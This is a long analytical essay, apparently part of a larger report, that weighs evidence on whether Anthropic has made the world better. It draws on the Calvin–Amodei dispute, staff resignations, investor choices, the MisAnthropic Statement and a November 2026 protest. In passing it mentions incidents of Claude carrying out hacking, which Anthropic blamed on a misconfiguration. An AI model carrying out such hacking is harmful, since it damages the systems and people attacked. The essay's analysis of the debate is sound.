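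Two replies to Nanda show that even this was disputed. One user had heard from surprisingly many people at leading AI policy groups that Anthropic's policy work mostly did not help, and knew of no regulation the company had supported. The policy groups' view was reported second-hand, and Anthropic has since backed SB 53, but the reply suggests that technical researchers and policy workers were judging different parts of the company. The other user worried that technical staff would leave policy to colleagues and so fail to notice if the company misbehaved, and thought "barely net positive" was far too low a standard for calling a company responsible.

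In 2026, a LessWrong writer gave the one-word verdict "uncertain" on whether Anthropic had been good overall. The writer compared the actual world with one in which only OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at the frontier, reasoning that a world with no frontier developers was never the likely alternative. The writer asked whether, in that world, the labs would work as closely with the UK's AI Security Institute, whether the field would expect hundreds of billions of dollars for safety work, and whether any company would run something like Glasswing, Anthropic's project to find security flaws in important software.

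The answers to these questions favour Anthropic, and the writer thought it was ahead of OpenAI on most measures of how carefully a company operates. They did not settle the matter, because an outsider cannot easily tell how much Anthropic sped up AI development or whether it made the right trade-offs. The value of the expected funding is also uncertain. Much of it would presumably come from people who own Anthropic shares, so its value would depend on whether they fund work that Anthropic would rather not see.

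Titles are a poor guide to where people stand. A list of supporters compiled from headlines would include Vendrov (2026) for *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, but he begins by explaining that he fled the San Francisco Bay Area because he could no longer bear the mixture of fear and greed there, which he says had paralysed him at Anthropic three years earlier. He asks readers to understand the company by imagining themselves as the physicists who had just watched the first nuclear test.

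### Nine complaints and nine sacrifices

The public exchange between Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei in October 2026 began after the leak of a draft federal AI safety law that Anthropic had sent to a small number of congressional offices. Calvin was among those who thought the draft would override too much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended it as the company's published proposals put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had answered complaints about details and missed the main one. Calvin then asked what kind of company Anthropic was, and listed nine things it had done in the past year.

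| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips; $500 billion of computing deals; Claude leading 26 per cent of AI development tasks; heavy spending of computing power on faster AI research | Ordinary business, and earlier than his call for the industry to slow down |
| A new scaling policy without the commitment to slow or stop alone; a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on the use of models inside the company | The company needs flexibility |
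| A letter to Congress that blamed incidents of hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei's own list also has nine items. Seven are Anthropic's support for SB 53, which he says the company wanted to be stronger; its filtering out of biological misuse; its clash with the US Department of War; its support for export controls; its detailed reports on its models; its essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*; and its gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. The other two, which Constantin (2026) picked out in *I take responsibility*, are that Anthropic refused to sell to companies under Chinese control and that it held back its Mythos model for four months.

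He presented these as choices that cost the company money and made the world safer, and thought they far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were real and doesn't think any of the choices was a scheme. But he suspects that in several cases other considerations, some of them invisible to the public, forced Anthropic to act as it did. If so, those choices are weaker evidence of what the company would do when free to choose.

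The delay of Mythos is the most impressive item, because four months is a long time in this industry. Anthropic had trained the model by February 2026 and released it to the public in June, letting only a few partners use it for cyber defence in between. But delaying a model's sale does not necessarily slow the company's own research, since staff may be able to use it in the meantime. Calvin complained that the compliance framework contained nothing binding on such internal use.

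One policy appears on both sides of the argument. Amodei counted *Policy on the AI Exponential* among Anthropic's good deeds, and Calvin counted the draft bill among its bad ones, though by Cimino's account the bill put the company's published framework into legal form. Both men could be right if the proposals were good and the drafting made them worse. Comparing a total of nine good deeds with nine bad ones cannot show this, and it also gives a $500 billion computing deal the same weight as a careless remark.

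The two men also used different tests. Amodei asked what Anthropic had given up with each choice. That is a reasonable test of sincerity but a poor measure of benefit, since a company can make a large sacrifice that changes nothing. Calvin's test was consistency. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, he argued that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have treated them as proof of recklessness. This is a good way to expose a double standard, and a fair judge would apply it to Amodei's list too. A critic who would praise OpenAI for holding back a model for four months ought to praise Anthropic for it.

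Neither man estimated how much any item changed the chance of catastrophe. A reader who accepts the race-to-the-top argument would excuse the chips and computing deals, but five complaints would remain, and Amodei largely concedes three of them.

### Which question each person answers

In this table, only Carlsmith, Nanda and the LessWrong writer directly address whether Anthropic's existence has made the world better, and two of the three leave the answer open.

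| Person | When | Position | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | November 2025 | Net positive in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like | Has its existence made the world better? |
| Neel Nanda | 2024 | Net harm is plausible; its policy work is probably better than other labs' | Has its existence made the world better? (open) Is it better than its rivals? (yes, on policy) |
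| LessWrong writer | 2026 | Uncertain overall, but ahead of OpenAI on most measures | Has its existence made the world better? (open) Is it better than its rivals? (yes) |
| Scott Alexander | October to December 2026 | Careful companies should not stop alone, and their staff need not quit | Is it good from now on? Should people work there? |
| Decker | November 2026 | Leading companies need their lead to pay for safety | Is it good from now on? |
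| Irving | November 2026 | A conditional or limited pause by one company would be good | Is it good from now on? (better if it pauses) |
| Mowshowitz | October to December 2026 | The best available, but insufficient | Is it better than its rivals? (yes) Does it behave responsibly? (not enough) |
| Buterin | November 2026 | Good intentions do not justify a race to be first | Does it behave responsibly? (no) |
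| Pace | December 2026 | A careful company that joins the race deserves condemnation too | Does it behave responsibly? (no) Should people work there? (no) |
| Nathan Calvin | October 2026 | Its actions look like those of a company trying to win the race | Does it behave responsibly? (doubtful) |
| Dario Amodei | October to December 2026 | Its costly safety choices far outweigh its mistakes | Does it behave responsibly? (yes) |

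## Decisions to join, leave or fund the company

People can sacrifice a lot by taking a job, giving up shares or turning down an investment, so these decisions are better evidence than forum posts that people mean what they say. They are often worse evidence of what people think about Anthropic's net impact, because someone choosing a job also weighs pay, family, colleagues and the other work they could do.

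Someone who joins Anthropic because they believe in it usually also earns a great deal there, so outsiders cannot tell how much that belief influenced the decision. An employee who leaves and gives up shares is acting against their own financial interest, which rules out greed as the motive, but they may still have left for reasons unrelated to the company's effect on the world.

### Joining: Joe Carlsmith

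Carlsmith published his essay on 3 November 2025, a few days after his last day at Open Philanthropy. He wrote it partly so that people would not take his move to Anthropic as a sign of more approval than he intended.

Carlsmith argues that Anthropic is net positive because it is unusually likely to take useful actions that frontier companies are well placed to take. He lists doing alignment research on frontier models and sharing it, demonstrating alarming behaviour in models, setting good industry norms, supporting the right regulations and pauses, and "freaking out at the right time". He thinks the good from these actions currently outweighs the harm from Anthropic's contribution to the race, to the earlier arrival of dangerous AI and to risky development.

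He admits two weaknesses in this. He is wary of relying on Anthropic to take such actions when they would badly hurt its business, as some of the most valuable ones, such as a pause, might. He also warns that any comparison with an industry without Anthropic has to account for what its staff would be doing instead. Leaving them out makes Anthropic look better than it should.

Other parts of the essay read like a critic's work. Carlsmith thinks the technology Anthropic is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and sees a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause this or play an important part. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem for us. In his view, the only good justification for trying to build it is that somebody else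 may do so anyway. He believes a wiser world would not allow any company to try. He also thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

Carlsmith argues that joining Anthropic could be right even if the company does harm. He concedes that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so a person who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. But an individual's work can have the opposite effect. Suppose Anthropic adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and a safety researcher there removes a hundredth of a percentage point that nobody else would have removed. Judging by consequences alone, the researcher was right to join, even though the company is still harmful.

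He accepts that a job may be morally unacceptable even if it has good consequences. But his intuition is that some safety researchers at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, are both doing good and acting rightly. He knows these people, so a sceptic might give his intuition less weight than he does.

Carlsmith also had reasons for taking the job that would apply to almost no one else. He thought his background made him well suited to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and after years of writing about AI development from a distance, he wanted to see it up close. He expects that if he leaves, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere. His decision to join is weak evidence about Anthropic's net impact, and so would be a decision to leave for that reason.

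### Leaving: Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, quotes him as saying that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, that neither was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his shares to leave and told her that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

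Coxon spent most of those three years at OpenAI. In *I Agree With Jacob*, an otherwise sympathetic blog post, paddo (2026) points out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a short time (estimates run from six weeks to four months) and left before any of his shares vested. He still made a real sacrifice, since he could have collected the shares by staying, but he had seen much less of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

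Coxon distinguished between the two companies. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well, but believe no one else will act responsibly and so feel they must get there first. This is close to Anthropic's account of why it exists, and Coxon left because he rejected the conclusion. He did not say whether the world would be safer if OpenAI and Google were racing without Anthropic. But his complaint was about Anthropic as well as the industry, and he denied Amodei's claim that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic.

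Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, Amodei had published an essay that raised the same concern about AI systems improving themselves, including at Anthropic. Coxon thought the remedy might have to be a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wanted developers to control their pace without halting training or technical progress. Coxon also thought a private company should not be the one to launch the final stage of the race. As paddo reads the essay, Amodei's plan was for Anthropic to set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch.

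The blogger's conclusion that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing" was fair in September but is now out of date. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh credits it for both steps, though neither is the ban that Coxon had in mind.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that several people who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was right that its staff believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, and said Anthropic was trying its best but not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. So his decision to stay is not evidence that he thinks the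 danger is small. He and Coxon seem to differ mainly about what a worried person should do, a question that also divides Alexander and his critics.

An earlier resignation is just as hard to classify. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 to study poetry. Newton writes that Sharma had become distressed about the pace of progress and about Anthropic's role in it. It is unclear from that description whether the industry-wide concern about pace or the concern about Anthropic mattered more.

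### Leaving: Shaya Zarkesh

Zarkesh's departure is much more direct evidence. In a letter published on 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh gave this as part of the reason for leaving: "I no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed." Few people in this debate have addressed so plainly whether the world is better off with the company than without it.

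Someone whose confidence that Anthropic does good had fallen from 90 to 55 per cent could write even this sentence and still think the company probably does more good than harm. Zarkesh made the harsher judgement, that the company's net impact is hard to justify, after spending about three months talking to people outside it. A survey of departing staff on their last day might have recorded Zarkesh as undecided.

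Zarkesh joined believing that Anthropic's founders understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them, and still thinks that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But Zarkesh grew disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would make any decision that risked falling behind. Zarkesh says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself.

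The letter gives two examples of Anthropic dropping safety policies because of competition. The company removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep business customers' data.

These examples of Anthropic's conduct bear on its net impact because Carlsmith's favourable verdict depends on what the company will do when doing good would hurt its business. He was already wary of relying on Anthropic to take actions that would cripple it. Zarkesh, who had been at the company for almost two years, thought it was reluctant to risk its position at all. The delayed training run is evidence that it will take such risks, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the delay weakens Anthropic's position.

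### Leaving: Ivan Vendrov

Vendrov's *Anthropic are the Good Guys* is harder to place. He was at Anthropic around 2023, and his essay of October 2026 is mostly about power. He imagines the founders meeting in a tent at a festival in the Nevada desert and deciding that nobody else can be trusted with the technology. They plan to gather knowledge and earn trust without seeking power for themselves. (He says openly that he made the scene up.)

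According to Vendrov, Anthropic generally does whatever increases its power, as long as this doesn't make it look like the bad guys, or at least no worse than Sam Altman. He thinks many of its staff sincerely pursue the good, that the company has made serious sacrifices, and that its people want to look good to themselves and to history as well as to the public. But he thinks thousands of people cannot coordinate around something as complicated as the actual good, so they coordinate around a simple story in which Anthropic is the responsible adult.

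Vendrov's best evidence comes from his own time at Anthropic, where he says the policy team explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser on AI. That would give it influence over questions as large as whether to go to war with China. Vendrov sees this as seeking a share of state power, even if those involved think they are only giving advice. He also argues that doing good means loving something specific, such as a person, a tree or a nation, and helping it flourish. He thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all fail this test.

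None of this makes him a supporter, but the argument about power doesn't show that he thinks Anthropic does net harm either. If Vendrov's account of the policy team is accurate, the effect of that influence depends on the advice the team gives.

### Investing in Anthropic, and sending people there

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. In 2025 he defended investing in the comments under Remmelt Ellen's essay about the company's researchers. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start. He also gives more as his wealth grows, and he thinks his donations are needed most if AI progresses quickly.

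Someone could sensibly buy Anthropic shares without approving of the company. Suppose $10 million of shares would be worth $5 million if AI progresses slowly and $100 million if it progresses fast. In the fast case, the shares would fund ten times as much safety research as the original cash, which is an advantage if that is when the world needs the research most. Even an investor who thought Anthropic harmful could buy them for this reason, provided the company would have raised the same money elsewhere.

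The argument is weaker if Tallinn's reputation helped Anthropic in ways his money did not. He conceded that having investors who shared its concerns might have helped Anthropic recruit its early staff, though he was not sure. He had hesitated to invest for this reason, and discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky around that time. Looking back on his own investment, rather than on Anthropic itself, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, but he accepted that a difference might still emerge.

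Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic for three reasons. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans and its views on safety, to take part in activities that he believes increase the risk to humanity's survival, or to become biased in the company's favour. The second reason comes close to a judgement that Anthropic does net harm. The third would be a good reason for anyone who wants to judge the company fairly, including someone who expects to judge it favourably.

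Tallinn thought Dai's refusal pointed to a fair criticism of Tallinn's own policy. On one theory, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way they do, so an investor is not excused by the fact that another would have stepped in. Dai replied that he did not rely on this theory, because he suspects that different people's choices are hardly linked. Carlsmith rejects a similar argument for Anthropic shutting down, because some developers would keep racing whatever the others did.

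Recommending a job is a smaller commitment than taking one, but it can influence many careers. Ellen complained in 2025 that 80,000 Hours still recommended that talented engineers join Anthropic. A reader replied that the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to list only roles with at least a vague connection to safety or alignment. But the reader thought some of these roles, including one in alignment fine-tuning, could plausibly improve the outcome only by making Anthropic more powerful.

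80,000 Hours could list an alignment job on its board while thinking that Anthropic does harm, just as Carlsmith's friends can do good work inside institutions he distrusts. But listing a job whose only benefit is a stronger Anthropic makes sense only if a stronger Anthropic is good. Both descriptions are from 2025, before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and before Coxon resigned, so they are poor evidence of what 80,000 Hours recommends now.

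### Why nobody can count these decisions as votes

Only a few of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees have publicly resigned over safety, but the share who think the company does net harm can't be inferred from that number. Ten public resignations in a year, for example, could happen if 1,000 employees, about a fifth of the staff, thought so and one in a hundred of them quit and gave that reason. The same number would resign if 3,000 employees, most of the staff, thought so and one in 300 of them did the same.

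Anthropic's pay gives employees who doubt the company both selfish and altruistic reasons to stay. According to a comment on Carlsmith's essay by someone familiar with the scheme, the company adds three dollars for every dollar of shares that relatively early employees give to charity, on up to half of their shares. For later employees, it adds one dollar, on up to a quarter. If an early employee gives away $100,000 of shares, charity therefore receives $400,000. An altruist with doubts about the company might stay until more shares vest and feel justified because they could then give more.

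A reader asked Carlsmith why someone working on Claude's character would accept shares that could lose value if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to take the shares for now and keep reconsidering, and said his reasons included his own security, his freedom and perhaps raising children, as well as donations. He added that refusing shares would not remove all such bias, since an employee on a cash salary may also fear making trouble.

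An Anthropic employee in the same discussion thought that shares were a tiny part of the problem. The employee felt more pressure from friends and colleagues, and from having a stable, prestigious job and inside knowledge. Another participant answered that people are often unaware of what influences them, so not noticing the money's influence is weak evidence that it has none. If the employee is right, staff who give all their shares away are still far from neutral. One commenter noted that friendships can bias critics too, because people who expect catastrophe also tend to spend time with one another. Journalists can also have personal ties to the company. Newton, who covered Coxon's resignation, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

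Most people who stay say nothing publicly about the company's net impact. One exception is an employee who joined in 2021 and wrote down conditions for quitting, some before starting and others as new issues arose. They include a severe or wilful violation of the responsible scaling policy, and the abolition without a good replacement of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. The written conditions make the decision to stay more informative, because staying implies that the employee thinks Anthropic has not met any of them.

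How informative this is depends on how precise the conditions are. Another LessWrong user asked why the 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy did not count as a violation. The user argued that if a company can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first, it was hard to see what would count, short of the employee deciding that Anthropic was bad for the world overall. The employee has not published the full list of conditions, so outsiders cannot check it against events.

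People who turn Anthropic down are even harder to count than employees who stay and keep quiet. New employees soon list the job on a professional profile or appear as authors of the company's research, but someone who ignores a recruiter's message leaves no public trace. Dai's refusal to invest is known only because he mentioned it.

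## Signed statements against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In three sentences, its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, of trading on its reputation for safety while weakening its pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

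The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the Center, a San Francisco nonprofit, had joined "a rare coalition of prominent figures" in signing the statement. But Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, names the Center as the organiser, and the contact addresses on the statement's website are the Center's own.

### What a signature commits someone to

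According to the statement's introduction, Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but the statement singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. A person could therefore sign while thinking that OpenAI is at least as dangerous.

"Not a safe AI company" is also an absolute judgement, and a company can be unsafe even if it is safer than its competitors. The statement is therefore consistent with the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which ranked Anthropic first. Three signatories hold senior posts at the institute: its chair Max Tegmark, its president Anthony Aguirre and its head of government affairs Jason Van Beek. David Krueger, one of the index's reviewers, also signed.

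A signature also doesn't show whether the signer thinks the world would be better without Anthropic. Mikhail Samin thinks its place at the frontier does net harm, while Nate Soares is unsure whether joining the race can be right, but both signed.

The statement also combines several claims, and people cannot sign only some of them. If 90 per cent of a group accepted each of six claims, and their views on each claim were independent, only 53 per cent would accept all six (0.9⁶). In practice, someone who accepts one claim is more likely to accept another, and many people will sign a text they mostly agree with. The number of signatures could therefore understate or overstate support for any single claim.

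### How well the charges hold up

By Constantin's account, the Center's first charge is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. The prospectus for the share offering largely supports this charge. Three weeks before the statement appeared, Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that self-improving AI is Anthropic's core business plan. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without self-improving AI. It also warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thought it mentioned this too briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

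He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, with the one exception of letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic later decided to delay a large training run, which is evidence against the view that it will give up nothing in the race. But the delay may be as short as six weeks, and it does not change Anthropic's plan to build self-improving AI.

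The second charge is that Anthropic weakened its responsible scaling policy in February 2026 by dropping its commitments to pause on its own. This is accurate, although the statement's claim that the company did so "quietly" is debatable, since the change soon drew public attention. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* then described a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, which gives developers a reason to loosen them further. This argument comes closer to a charge of net harm than anything in the statement, because it describes how one company's weaker commitments could raise the risk from all AI companies. It applies equally to any other developer that weakens its commitments.

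Anthropic continued to cite its scaling policy in its own defence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September by pointing to its model testing and to the policy, "which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally seven months earlier. This is a good example of what the signatories mean by safety branding, though the description of the policy may be the newspaper's and not Anthropic's.

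The evidence for the third charge, about lobbying, is the most mixed. The Center says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and the statement calls the regulation it wanted "self-serving". The draft federal bill that leaked in October would have overridden much state law, which would suit any large developer. But Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, on which it was based, and weaker in others. Anthropic had also backed California's SB 53. A company that only wanted lighter rules would have had little reason to support that law, though supporting it doesn't excuse Anthropic's efforts to weaken others.

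The statement's last sentence, about amassing power, depends more on interpretation. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving the founders a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the trust that is supposed to oversee it. This shows who holds power inside Anthropic, but a prospectus can't settle whether the company is reckless in seeking power over the rest of the world.

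The statement is only three sentences long and gives no evidence. The EA Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises an earlier, more specific attack on Anthropic's governance. The allegation was that the company put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after OpenAI was criticised for the same practice. This could be checked by asking former employees and reading their contracts.

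### Who signed

The statement's website listed 92 people on 18 November. The breakdown below assigns each person to one group, based on their affiliations and the work they are known for.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers, organisers and campaigners | 25 | Nate Soares, Max Tegmark, Geoffrey Irving, Dan Hendrycks |
| Academics outside AI safety | 40 | Steven Pinker, Laurence Tribe, Peter Scholze |
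| Writers, campaigners on other issues and other public figures | 16 | Bill McKibben, Joanne Harris, Baburam Bhattarai |
| People from other AI companies or open-technology groups | 9 | Thomas Wolf, Igor Babuschkin |
| People who favour faster AI | 2 | Guillaume Verdon, George Hotz |

Someone else would classify a few of these people differently. The philosopher Huw Price is among the academics, but he also helped found a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher, is in the fourth row and could reasonably be in the first. Moving half a dozen such people into the safety group would still leave it a minority, at about a third of the list instead of 27 per cent.

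The 25 are also not a representative sample of people who work on AI safety. Eight come from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group ControlAI and the PauseAI groups. Colleagues probably discussed the statement before signing, so their signatures are not eight independent judgements. None of the 92 signatories lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The academics include about a dozen mathematicians, three of whom won the Fields Medal, and seven philosophers. Some of the others know AI well. Judea Pearl won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Thomas Dietterich is a former president of the main American association for AI research. But law professors and number theorists have no special knowledge of whether Anthropic has made extinction more likely, so their signatures are better evidence of the company's reputation among prominent intellectuals.

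The order of the names suggests that the organisers wanted to show this. Pinker, a psychologist, comes first, followed by Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and Tribe, a scholar of constitutional law. Tegmark, the first person from the safety group, is eleventh, and 12 of the last 16 names belong to that group. Putting the most famous and least expected names at the top makes sense for a public appeal on the eve of a share offering, but would be odd for a survey of AI safety experts.

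Some signatories have a commercial interest too. Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Verdon and Hotz run companies that make AI hardware. They may be sincere, but a competitor's signature deserves the same skepticism as praise from an Anthropic shareholder.

### How opponents came to sign the same text

Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", but he thought they all recognised the danger of a company convincing itself that its own dominance is good for everyone. They even disagree about effective altruism, the movement that produced many of the safety signatories. Émile Torres signed as an "anti-TESCREAL activist", meaning an opponent of a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism.

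A dispute in July 2026 helps explain why supporters of open technology are on the same list as people who want AI development to stop. That month Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed, and that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline.

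People who want powerful models to be freely available would see Anthropic's refusal to release its own as an attempt to protect its business from cheaper competition. Many safety campaigners would count it in the company's favour, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Both groups could sign a statement condemning self-serving regulation, but the first would mean rules that burden open models, while the campaigners would mean a federal bill that overrides stricter state laws.

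Some of the signatories want opposite remedies, which matters for judging Anthropic's net impact. If Anthropic gave in to the supporters of open models, many of the safety signatories would think it had become more dangerous. The most common charge against Anthropic within the safety community is that it has brought superintelligence closer. People who want AI built as fast as possible presumably don't share that objection, so their signatures add to the total but not to the support for that charge.

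### Anthropic's defence and an objection from the safety side

Anthropic answered its critics that autumn in general terms. In September it told reporters that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. After the share offering, a spokesperson repeated to Nolan that the company wanted to create a race to the top on safety, and said it remained true to its vision of AI systems "that put safety and humans at the center".

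The safety index broadly supports the claim that Anthropic's safeguards compare well with its rivals', but this doesn't answer the charge that Anthropic is unsafe by an absolute standard. The race to the top is a better answer, but it requires Anthropic to keep the commitments it wants other companies to copy, and critics charge that it has weakened them. Anthropic could reply, as Scott Alexander has argued, that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful.

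Alexander published "Against SURA" 18 days before the statement appeared. Someone who agrees with him could accept every factual charge in the statement and still refuse to sign, because its last sentence is a call to reject Anthropic's pursuit of power, and his Plan C depends on a careful company being in the lead.

Mowshowitz had written in October that people's views of Anthropic depend on which parts they care about most and on what they think would be sufficient. The statement lists no benefits to weigh against the harms, and it sets no standard that a safe AI company would have to meet. This makes it easier for people with different standards to sign, but others will find it harder to tell what the signatories want Anthropic to do.

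### The protest of 19 November

The day after the statement appeared, more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. There was also a protest in New York. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that the protesters' worries ranged from a financial bubble in AI to companies using models they can't control for their own research. Krueger, the professor who had signed the statement, gave a speech, and Coxon also attended.

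Police arrested four people for blocking the front doors, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). A police lieutenant said all four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. By then, most of the crowd had left.

The protest is better evidence of how strongly some people feel, because standing outside on a cold day after a week of heavy rain takes more commitment than filling in a form, and risking arrest takes more still. But it doesn't show any more clearly what they think of Anthropic's net impact. The main demand was a ban on recursive self-improvement, which some protesters explicitly wanted to apply to other AI companies too. A person could have joined because the share offering had brought cameras to Anthropic that day, without thinking any worse of Anthropic than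 of OpenAI.

The protest and statement figures also can't be added to get a total number of critics, because Krueger and anyone else who both signed and marched would be counted twice.

### Why signatures cannot serve as a poll

About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to the Swiss news report *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). If that total includes the 92 named on the site, about 340 signatories remain unclassified. The share who work on AI safety could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if none of the 340 do, to 84 per cent, if they all do.

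A larger total would reveal little about how common the view is, because a list of signatures doesn't show how many people had the chance to sign. If the organisers approached 150 prominent people and 92 agreed, most of those they asked were willing to condemn Anthropic in public. If they approached 1,000 to get the same 92, more than nine in ten refused or never replied. Anyone could also sign through the website, and nobody knows how many people read the statement there without signing.

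Signatories enter a name and email address on the site's form and can add a title and affiliation. The organisers then email each person to confirm the signature. People can't use the form to register disagreement or partial agreement, so there is no way to tell from the signatures who read the statement and thought it unfair and who never heard of it. The total can only rise unless people withdraw their names, and a jump may only mean that a popular website linked to the statement.

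The missing names are just as hard to interpret. Coxon, who joined the protest the next day, is not among the 92 named signatories. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of Anthropic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, are also missing. They may be among the unnamed signatories, or they may have disliked the wording or the other people signing. Hendrycks has also said that some groups agreed in private but were afraid to sign.

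Signatures supporting Anthropic would have the same defects. For example, someone could sign a letter backing the company in its dispute with the US Department of War because they thought the government was abusing its power, and still believe that the world would be safer without Anthropic. Comparing the number of names on such a letter with the 430 would mostly measure how well each group of organisers had publicised its statement.

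## How opinion moved from 2022 to 2026

Nobody appears to have asked the same people the same question about Anthropic twice. The closest substitute is to compare what individuals wrote at different times. Only a few people have left such a record, and most of them write about AI constantly, so their statements are better evidence of how opinions changed than of how many people changed their minds.

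### The same people at two dates

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Scott Alexander published *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He compared the friendly relations between AI safety researchers and AI companies to an imagined world in which oil companies and Greenpeace go to the same parties. He wrote that well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had, like its predecessors, turned to building the thing it was meant to guard against, but that "it's probably only a matter of time".

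Alexander nevertheless opposed a campaign to shame AI companies. He thought it would most hurt the companies that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would hand the lead to companies such as Facebook. He asked whether people would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044, using dates he admitted were made up. He conceded that a thirty-year delay might be worthwhile.

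He made much the same argument four years later in "Against SURA", so his view on whether to press the careful companies to stop has hardly changed. However, he seems to have become more favourable to a pause. In 2022 he thought an agreement with China sounded "really hard", though he conceded that aligning AI might be even harder. By 2026 a global pause was his first choice.

Buterin, who has considered Alexander a hero since his teens, thinks Alexander's current position is the exact opposite of the ideals Alexander held in the 2010s. If Alexander did abandon those ideals, he had done so by August 2022, before Anthropic had released a product, so the company's later conduct can't be the reason.

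In December 2022, months after he made this argument, Katja Grace summarised it in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* and questioned whether it was a good enough reason to dismiss the idea of a slowdown.

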